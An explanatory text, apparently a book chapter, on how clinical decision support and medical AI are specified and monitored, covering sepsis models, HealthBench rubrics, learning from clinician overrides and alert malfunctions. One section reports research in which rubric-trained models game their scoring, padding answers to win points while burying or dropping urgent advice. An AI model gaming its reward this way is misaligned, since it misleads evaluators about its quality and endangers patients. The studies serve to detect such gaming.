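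In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London and elsewhere published the AI Clinician, a program that looked for better doses in past records. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which actions bring the highest reward over time. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, put the parts of this method into clinical terms: the state describes the patient, the action is a treatment, and the reward marks results as good or bad. The developers of the AI Clinician explained their own choices when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered their critics. They had built the system like this:

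1. They took the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis from a database of intensive care in Boston, split each stay into four-hour blocks, and sorted the blocks into 750 states, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes.
2. They defined an action as a dose of fluid combined with a dose of vasopressor, and allowed only actions that doctors had taken relatively often.
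3. They estimated from the records how likely a patient in state *s* who received action *a* was to be in each possible state *s′* four hours later.
4. They based the reward on whether the patient survived for 90 days.
5. They calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value of a state is the estimated chance of surviving from there with the best available choices:

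*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)

Suppose dose A takes 70 percent of patients to a state with an 80 percent chance of survival and the rest to one with a 40 percent chance. Dose A's value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68 percent. If dose B takes everyone to a state with a 65 percent chance, the program recommends A without a doctor having to say why A is better.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients whose doses came closest to its advice survived most often, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. This is weak evidence that the advice would save lives, because patients who respond normally to treatment may be more likely both to receive typical doses and to survive.

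In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticized the system, arguing that it should respond to blood pressure, for which the recommended minimum was 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improved short-term measurements had sometimes reduced long-term survival. They had a good case for not using blood pressure as a proxy, but their own reward, survival at 90 days, has other drawbacks. Patients' records averaged about 14 blocks, so the program had to work out from a single result which of about 14 decisions had mattered. The reward also counts survival with severe disability as a full success, and ignoring disability is a value judgment.

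The dispute over evaluation was more serious. The researchers couldn't observe patients treated by the AI's policy, so they estimated its results from patients whose doctors had happened to make the same choices. This technique, called importance sampling, can produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients received neither drug nor fluid because they were barely ill, and 49 of them survived. A policy of never treating anyone would have an estimated survival rate of 98 percent, because the calculation would exclude the other 950 patients.

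Jeter and colleagues found this effect in their own version of the system, where giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI's score couldn't have the same cause because the AI recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That answers the specific criticism, but a method that can score withholding treatment from everyone so highly isn't good evidence for any other policy. The estimate can also depend on very few patients. If doctors matched the AI's choice half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would have treatment that matched it in all 14 blocks.

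The critics' test had its own weaknesses. It used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, so it left out the decision whether to start either one. The developers called the system a proof of concept that was far from ready for patients. They also showed that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, the program had few examples of that action to learn from.

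Later researchers tried to include more clinical knowledge in the reward. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed decisions. Their reward combined important causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines. It reflects more of what doctors care about, but a reward inferred from doctors' decisions can also reflect their habits, and someone has to choose which causes and indicators to include.

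In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), other researchers built a tool for clinicians on the AI Clinician's model and asked clinicians to react to its advice. Some negotiated with the tool, taking part of a recommendation and changing the rest. The researchers also warn that the effect of a treatment on an individual sepsis patient is "largely unknowable".

That problem remained in October 2026, eight years after the AI Clinician, when researchers were still judging sepsis advice by expert opinion and estimates from old records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which critical care physicians received AI advice on patient cases. Experts had scored the possible treatments for each case, and the researchers treated the highest-scoring one as optimal. They also estimated the AI policy's value from past records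 they had set aside.

### Points for an answer

A chatbot's reply to a health question seldom has a measurable result, so its developers depend on expert opinion from the start. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available.

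Suppose someone who takes warfarin writes that a doctor has just prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A physician might write three criteria: the answer tells the patient to call the prescriber or a pharmacist before taking it (+10), lists signs of bleeding (+5), or tells the patient to stop taking warfarin without asking anyone (−8). Three answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Call first (+10) | Bleeding signs (+5) | Stop warfarin (−8) | Score |
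|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | (10 − 8)/15 = 13% |
| B | No | Yes | No | 5/15 = 33% |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | (15 − 8)/15 = 47% |

Answer C contains dangerous advice but scores higher than B, which is only incomplete. A physician who disagreed with this ranking couldn't reverse it by raising the penalty, because even the maximum of −10 would only bring C down to a tie with B.

The physicians therefore had to decide both what to look for and how much weight to give each good or bad feature. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for its weights and no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. A rule coded from a vague guideline can have the same weakness.

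Physicians also disagreed about whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians on 34 widely used criteria. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. That was better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35 percent of cases.

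Differences in how strict physicians were explained very little of the variation. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4 percent where the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain. People who write test cases can therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, such as whether the patient still takes warfarin. The gain would be modest, because this factor explained only about 3 percent of the variation. A developer also wouldn't want to remove every gap, since a good answer often has to include a question about what is missing.

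HealthBench has had several successors. *ClinConsensus* covers 2,500 cases from Chinese practice, with 30 criteria for each. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional contains 525 tasks, about a third of which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail. *MDIA* (2026) says OpenAI selected the tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and points to a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models publishes the test that ranks them.

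A harder subset of the original, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations. Leading models scored 32 percent on it when it came out, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026). In November 2026, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, compared these models when they reasoned before answering:

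| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B (NAVER) | 51.5 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 36.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 23.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 23.1 | 49.3 |

NAVER used a different grading model from OpenAI's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those OpenAI published. They also aren't corrected for length, although longer answers tend to meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional has an official length correction, which *InclusionMed* (2026) applies.

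Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on HealthBench Hard but first on a set of difficult specialist exam questions. The rubric evidently measures something other than medical knowledge, which may be a better way of talking to patients or just a style of answer that scores well.

### More points, worse advice

Developers can also use a rubric to train a model. The model writes several answers to the same question, a second model scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. The comparison of frontier models cites work by Gunjal and colleagues in which this method brought substantial gains on HealthBench over training on a single overall rating.

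Physicians advised NAVER's project, but they didn't write the criteria that its model learned from. The company started with Google's Gemma 4 31B and generated imaginary consultations based on the skills that South Korea requires of new doctors. A language model from another company then wrote a rubric for each of 10,000 consultations, and Gemma used the rubrics to judge the answers. For a final round of training, Gemma both wrote and applied new rubrics.

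The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. In one test, judges were about 27 percent more accurate with experts' criteria than with model-written criteria. In another, models overestimated quality when they scored with rubrics they had written. NAVER's model did improve on tests that used physicians' criteria and a different judge, more than doubling Gemma's score on HealthBench Hard. Its exam results barely changed, so the training probably affected how it answers more than what it knows.

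Two other experiments found that such gains can hide a decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics by adding up the points each answer earned. It then measured coverage, the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness, its score on physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

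The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

The researchers saw the incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. A long reply could therefore earn enough easy points to offset a serious fault, as answer C did in the warfarin example.

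Length alone didn't explain the decline. When the researchers made the answers 42 percent shorter, appropriateness reached only 27.1. It reached 34.9 when they kept every criterion word for word but grouped related ones, and gave an answer a group's points only if it satisfied the whole group. In the warfarin example, the instruction to call first and the penalty for stopping warfarin would form one group, so answers A and C would get no credit for the instruction because they incur the penalty.

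*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with another model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answers for 85.8 percent of questions, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant.

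Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that their training rubrics covered too few faults. About 90 percent of the points in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9 percent concerned errors or things to avoid. In HealthBench, the shares were roughly 76 and 22 percent. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way an answer could mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss of appropriateness to adding up points. Both explanations could be right. Grouping the criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing penalties could account for some of the rest.

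If a rubric scores each criterion separately, a model can make up for missing a vital point by including several trivial ones. Grouping criteria can prevent this, but it requires a more capable and more expensive judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that a judge had wrongly credited, the most common fault, in about a third of cases, was that the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

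The judges in both experiments were also language models, and the trained models were small, so physicians might rate the answers differently. Still, an informatician would recognize the pattern from alert counts and acceptance rates. A developer who reported only the rubric score would announce an improvement, but reading a few dozen answers would raise doubts about it.

### Three overrides in the log

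Hospitals already store many clinical judgments, because clinicians override most of the alerts they see. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these decisions as training data. When a system recommends *r* and the clinician does *a′* instead, the paper treats the choice as evidence that the clinician prefers *a′* for that patient. Chatbot developers train their models on similar comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers.

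The proposal, which comes from a company called Altitude, estimates a reward *R* for each action from these choices:

*P*(clinician prefers *a′* to *r*) = *σ*(*β* × [*R*(*a′*) − *R*(*r*)])

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability and gives 50 percent when the two rewards are equal. The factor *β* represents how much to trust the clinician's choice. It rises with *κ*, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the clinician's skill in that area: *β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*.

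Singh and colleagues account for clinicians' skill because of a problem they call suppression bias. Suppose a system correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have never prescribed the drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A system that counted every clinician's choice equally would learn to stop recommending it.

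Weighting clinicians' choices by skill can fix this, but only with suitable weights. Suppose skill, *κ*, is 0.2 for the 35 clinicians who override the recommendation and 0.9 for the 15 who accept it, and each choice counts as a vote of weight *β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*, with *β*₁ = 1. If *β*₀ is 0.1, the recommendation wins by 15 to 10.5. If *β*₀ is 2, it loses by 77 to 43.5. The clinicians' choices are the same in both cases, so what the system learns from them depends on the developer's choice of *β*₀.

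The system rates clinicians as more skilled when its own reward model predicts their choices well, so a clinician who is right when the model is wrong could lose influence. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and would check the results against patients' later outcomes. They acknowledge that this needs careful methods, because a patient admitted to hospital after an override might have been admitted anyway.

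The reward also depends on the payment contract, so the same action can earn a higher reward for one patient than for another in the same condition because their insurers pay differently. The company favors contracts that pay for good results, but tying the reward to the contract is still a decision about the objective, much like the choice of cost in the care-management score.

The hardest part is finding out what an override meant. Three clinicians might each reject the recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor:

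| What happened | Entry in the log | What the system should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The patient once had ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid that the drug can cause | Rejected | Don't recommend it to such patients |
| The clinician had no time to explain the drug and planned to do so at the next visit | Rejected | Nothing about the drug; ask again at the next visit |
| The patient understood the drug and refused it | Rejected | Keep offering it to similar patients, but respect this one's choice |

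Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five categories: information the system lacks, clinical disagreement, workflow, local protocol and lack of skill. The ketoacidosis case belongs to the first category if the ketoacidosis is missing from the record, and otherwise to the second. The hurried clinician's override belongs under workflow, a category Singh and colleagues would exclude from training.

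No category is specifically for a patient's refusal. It could count as information the system lacks, and "patient preference" is mentioned as a reason clinicians might select from a menu. If the system treated refusals of a drug as clinical disagreement, it would learn to treat the drug as worse for the kinds of people who tend to refuse it. Some may refuse because they can't afford it, and the system might then stop suggesting it for poorer patients.

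The way rejections are labeled can change the conclusion. Suppose clinicians accept 40 of 100 drug recommendations and reject 60. If 30 of the rejections were due to lack of time and 20 to patients' refusals, only 10 reflected a judgment that the drug was wrong. Clinicians then agreed with 40 of the 50 recommendations they decided on the merits, or 80 percent.

Singh and colleagues would infer most labels from what the clinician did instead of following the recommendation, the clinician's earlier overrides, and the choices of the clinician's peers. They want any menu to take one or two clicks, since even ten seconds per recommendation would be too long. But a hurried clinician may pick whichever reason is quickest to select, and a wrong label could do more harm than a missing one.

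An informatician can check the labels against the chart. If the drug appears at the next visit, the clinician was probably short of time. If a note records a conversation about side effects, the patient may have refused. Nobody could check every override, since Singh and colleagues expect 50 clinicians to produce at least 500,000 records in six months. But a random sample of about 385 overrides would be enough to estimate the share with a given cause to within five percentage points. An informatician could also notice causes that no menu includes, as when doctors typed that the cyclosporine was in eye drops.

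Someone should also keep a list of recommendations that the system has stopped making. Once it drops one, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so if dropping it was a mistake, no new evidence can correct that. Singh and colleagues warn that every routine measure could still look good, with few overrides and stable estimates of skill. They have not yet reported results from testing the proposal, which grew out of work on a single platform.

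### Where the specification goes

People who favor learning from judgments can argue that it makes explicit specification unnecessary. Experts don't have to explain how they recognize a good decision, and a trained model can answer questions nobody anticipated. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model's appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3 when it learned only by imitating example answers, with no points.

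Training on clinicians' judgments still requires people to specify what the AI should learn, through their choice of experts, criteria and weights. Someone selected those example answers, just as someone chose survival at 90 days, set a penalty at −8 or decided whose overrides should count. The best evidence comes from the same experiment, in which appropriateness was 36.7 when the judge gave one overall score for the whole list of criteria, but 26.0 when separate points were added up. The criteria were identical, so the difference came entirely from the scoring method, which most physicians would have taken for a technical detail.

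The reply is the stronger argument, but the methods are still useful. Saying how to judge an answer takes much less work than writing a rule for every possible question, and a clinician can read and dispute a rubric more easily than computer code. The disadvantage is that mistakes are harder to correct after training. If the amiodarone reminder uses the wrong interval, an informatician can find the line and change it. A badly chosen rubric weight doesn't correspond to any line in the finished model, so correcting it usually means retraining the model.

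A hospital that buys the model may never see the rubric. The hospital's informaticians can ask the vendor how the points were combined, who wrote the criteria and whether longer answers scored higher. They can also write a short rubric for their own patients' questions, in which some errors disqualify an answer regardless of what else it contains. In the warfarin example, that would rank answer C below B, as a pharmacist would.

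## Finding faults after deployment

A rule that works in a background trial in the months before it goes live may no longer work three years later, after the pharmacy has changed its codes, the vendor has upgraded the software and the hospital has begun to admit different patients. A hospital can check whether its rules still work by looking at how often each alert fires, what clinicians type when they override it, what they complain about, and what happens to the patients.

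Where to look first depends on whether the fault is a malfunction or drift. In a malfunction, a rule or model does not behave as its designers intended. This tends to cause a sudden change in the number of alerts, or to prompt comments from clinicians who can see that an alert makes no sense. Drift is a change in patients, practice or data that alters how well a model performs. The software runs as before, so the first sign may be a gradual change in the share of patients who trigger alerts. Only outcome data can show whether the alerts are still right.

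A model can also perform poorly at one hospital from its first day because the patients there differ from the ones its developers studied. The alert counts then look steady, so the hospital will find the problem only if it compares the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes.

### Four faults at the Brigham

The Brigham's amiodarone reminder began to fail in November 2009, when the record system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099 and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their doctors still got reminders. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one replaced them.

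In February 2013 Adam Wright, an informatics researcher with a PhD rather than a medical degree, was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of vendors' products and happened to choose this reminder as an example. It didn't appear for several test patients whose records showed more than a year on amiodarone without a thyroid test. Staff fixed the rule the next day, about 39 months after it broke.

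To estimate how many reminders were lost, Wright and colleagues fitted a trend to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and for quiet weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the system produced 23,519, so about 29 percent were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing reminders, because the same reminder can appear several times for one person.

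The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for unusual patterns. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the alert for testing two-year-olds stood out immediately. It had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while the alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual.

Staff were supposed to log every edit, but their log showed no change to the rule since 2006, and a software fault had garbled a second, automatic log. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. The tapes showed that someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking, without filling in any values. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so no toddler qualified. The researchers suspect that the editor had opened the wrong rule by mistake. Somebody later removed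 the conditions, again without recording it.

The other two faults produced too many alerts instead of too few. After a software upgrade that staff had considered low-risk, reminders appeared for patients they couldn't apply to, including reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear in the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy. In the last case, a separate service that classified drugs restarted and began to report that no drug was an antiplatelet, so an alert recommending aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients appeared even for those already taking one.

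| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | Drug code changed | About 39 months | 9,774 missing | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test at age two | Accidental edit | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers, after it had ended |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Users, at once |
| Antiplatelet drugs | Classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users, almost at once |

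The faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years, while those that multiplied them lasted for days or weeks. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but a plausible reason is that users could see that a mammogram prompt for a baby boy was wrong, while they had no reason to complain about alerts that never appeared, such as the heart alert that eye drops suppressed.

Complaints may not reach anyone who can act on them. Wright and colleagues found that clinicians often knew about the malfunctions while the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly didn't. Users reported the antiplatelet fault almost immediately, but several teams needed most of three weeks to find its cause.

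### How common malfunctions are

The researchers also emailed a survey to a professional mailing list for chief medical information officers. Twenty-nine replied, of whom 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had at least one a year. Twenty-four said they had found malfunctions through user reports, nine through testing and six through reviews of alert performance. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and only two were very confident. People who had experienced malfunctions were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are across the country. On the other hand, respondents may have undercounted malfunctions, because they could only report the ones they knew about.

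Fourteen of the 29 officers had noticed a malfunction while using the system themselves. This is the survey's best evidence for hybrid roles, because these officers used the system as clinicians and also knew what the alert was meant to do. But they can miss faults in alerts outside their own practice. An informatician who practices pediatrics, for example, would not notice that the amiodarone reminder had gone missing.

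In 2018, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, analyzed a larger collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 American health organizations. The researchers gathered the cases through 92 interviews at five sites, an online survey, and their examination of alert counts and override comments.

| How people found the malfunction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Report from a user | 37 |
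| Review of alert counts | 17 |
| Review of override comments | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Review of the drug and test codes that rules rely on | 2 |
| Demonstration of the system | 1 |
| Investigation of a different fault | 1 |

In 33 cases the alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, since users report what they see. In another 14 cases, the alert appeared for the right patients but with the wrong text or action. One alert suggested adding sickle cell disease to a patient's problem list, and the only reason users could select for declining was that the patient didn't have gestational diabetes. In the last three cases, the alert slowed down the whole record system.

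Mistakes in turning a sound design into software caused 14 of the malfunctions, and mistakes in the design itself caused 11. So more than a third arose when informaticians and their colleagues were specifying and building rules. New codes that nobody had added to a rule caused another 10, and defects in the vendor's software caused 10 more. At one hospital, the flu vaccine reminder failed to come on in two separate years because the staff member who switched it on each year was on leave.

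### What a count can catch

One case from the 2018 collection contrasts with the amiodarone reminder. A hospital sent its orders for scans to an outside service, which returned advice on whether each scan was appropriate. A fault in the connection cut off the advice for four days. Nobody complained, but the hospital found out because an automatic check detected that an alert which normally fired more than 1,000 times a day had stopped firing.

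The same check would have had trouble catching the amiodarone fault. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of √*λ*. The lead alert should have fired about 208 times a day, with a standard deviation of about 14, so chance can't plausibly explain a day with no alerts. The amiodarone reminder should have fired about 28 times a day, with a standard deviation of about 5. During the fault it averaged about 20, which is only 1.5 standard deviations low, and a working alert would have a day that low every couple of weeks.

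Adding up the counts makes the fault easier to see. Over 30 days, the reminder should have fired about 840 times, with a standard deviation of 29, but it fired about 600 times, a shortfall of eight standard deviations. Real counts vary more than this, because one patient can trigger several alerts and weekends are quiet, but the fault should still have been visible in monthly totals. However, it is hard to know what total to expect, and the decline was so gradual that each month's total looked much like the one before.

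Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six statistical methods on four Brigham alerts with known faults. Five methods detected the gap in the lead alert and a fault in a vaccine alert. Only the sixth, E-Divisive with Median, detected the amiodarone fault. A hospital that installed only one of these methods could therefore miss a class of failures.

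The test also used only alerts with known faults, so it can't show how often the methods would raise false alarms about alerts that work. If a method wrongly flagged each working alert on one day in 1,000, a hospital with 201 alerts would get a false alarm about every five days. False alarms can cause alert fatigue in informaticians too. A statistical method also can't distinguish a fault from a harmless change, such as staff switching off a seasonal alert on purpose.

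A bigger limitation of counts is that they don't reveal faults present from the start, because an alert that has always fired for the wrong patients produces steady numbers. Just over half of the 68 malfunctions had been present since the alert went live. Override comments are a good source of evidence for these faults. At one hospital, an alert recommended insulin for patients in the emergency department, and clinicians kept typing that the patient had already had it. A researcher read the comments and found that the rule had failed to detect some earlier doses.

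Hospitals can also test rules on fictional patients. This is roughly how the amiodarone fault came to light, but a permanent test patient might not have revealed it. One set up before November 2009 would have had the old code, so the reminder would have kept appearing. The tester has to enter a new prescription each time, as a doctor would. The software that Wright and colleagues recommend would have prevented the fault. It lists every rule, order set and form that depends on a code before anyone changes it.

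### Mayo Clinic's isolation alert

When a count reveals a change, somebody still has to explain it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation at Mayo Clinic, which runs hospitals in several American states. An informatics physician, an informatics nurse, an informatics trainee and two analysts used the record system's built-in reporting tools to examine hospital alerts from January to June 2023.

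In those six months the system generated 51,132,636 alert events. Nearly 93 percent were passive or never appeared on a screen. The other 3.7 million were interruptions and came from about 1,500 different alerts. Eleven of those alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

Eight of the 11 had been steady throughout. The most frequent, which asked doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home, appeared 303,166 times, and clinicians took no action 99 percent of the time. The team took the list to an existing panel of more than thirty clinicians, analysts and managers, who reviewed all the leading alerts in one session. The panel explained that pharmacists and doctors share the job of checking home medicines, and that the alert appeared when a doctor started before the pharmacist had finished. Diagnoses such as depression in the patient's list of past and present problems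 triggered an alert about suicide risk, whatever the reason for the admission. Four of the eight existed mainly to satisfy regulations.

The remaining three alerts had risen sharply. One, which the panel had never heard of, warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10 percent of overridden alerts.

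The team therefore set up two groups. The technical group went through the alert's triggers, its history and the types of staff who received it, and found no error in the logic and no change during the period. The other group included clinicians and managers from the site with the most overrides, and they had plenty to say:

- Around the time of the surge, Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 and begun to require masks only around high-risk patients.
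- The alert had started out as a surveillance list for infection-control administrators. Somebody had later modified it to interrupt nurses and doctors.
- Bedside nurses at the site thought that checking isolation rules was the administrators' job. Many of the nurses were new, because turnover was high.
- The site had more complicated patients and infection protocols than the rest of Mayo.

The dashboard showed the alert's name, the month and the site, but it could not have shown any of these explanations. An analyst who saw only the dashboard might have spent weeks looking for a bug. The explanations are less certain than the counts, because the link to masking rests on timing and on what staff told the team, and nobody measured how much each cause contributed.

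The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting them. The paper describes the result as an improvement but gives no counts from after the redesign.

Al Wahsh and colleagues call the isolation alert a malfunction because they define the word broadly, as any undesired output. By the narrower definition it was closer to drift, since the hospital changed while the rule stayed the same. Their method is also poorly suited to finding silent failures, because it starts with the alerts that clinicians override most, and an alert that has stopped firing drops to the bottom of that list.

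### The Epic Sepsis Model

Learned models can go wrong in the same ways, but their most important faults don't show up in the number of alerts. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. It turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital sets its own threshold.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the Epic model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, substantially worse than Epic had reported. A later review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, gives the sensitivity as 33 percent and the positive predictive value as 12 percent. At those rates, in 1,000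 such hospitalizations the model would alert for 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis, miss the other 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

Epic's own figures weren't false, but they depended on how the company defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to patients. A hospital that checked the model against its own billing codes might have been satisfied. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection.

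DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* conflates this study's findings with the model's problems during the pandemic. The study used records from 2018 and 2019, so the model was already performing poorly at Michigan before the pandemic began.

Drift is a better description of what happened next. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the counts supported the nurses, using data from Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first case with the third week after it:

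| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients triggering an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals had canceled routine operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14 percent of those who remained. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, which added to the work of staff who were already stretched.

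The nurses were right about the workload, but the study didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate. Very sick patients should trigger more alerts. The researchers point out that even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, since many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

A chart of alert rates might have given some warning. Across the four systems, the share of patients triggering alerts had stayed at 9 or 10 percent for eight weeks, and it reached 15 percent in the second week after the first case. But in March 2020 it was already obvious that the patients had changed. Routine measurement is more useful for detecting slower drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, fitted to intensive care records from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one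 more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89, a change too small for a nurse to notice when spread over most of a decade.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It beat the original at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The sites still differed a great deal:

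| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital that used another hospital's alert threshold could therefore get very different results. The model did best where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worst at the two large referral centers, where sepsis more often began during a complicated stay. The researchers also had to exclude up to 30 percent of sepsis cases at a site because those patients became septic within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on such early scores without a blood count.

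The model's measured performance can depend as much on how a hospital evaluates it as on the patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, where the unadjusted model ran without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them. The hour-by-hour evaluation also found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

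The first method makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay. These stays are usually short, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

A common remedy for excess alerts is to silence a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. Tuttle and colleagues found that it lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53, hardly better than chance. If the first alert is a false alarm, silencing can block a later true alert.

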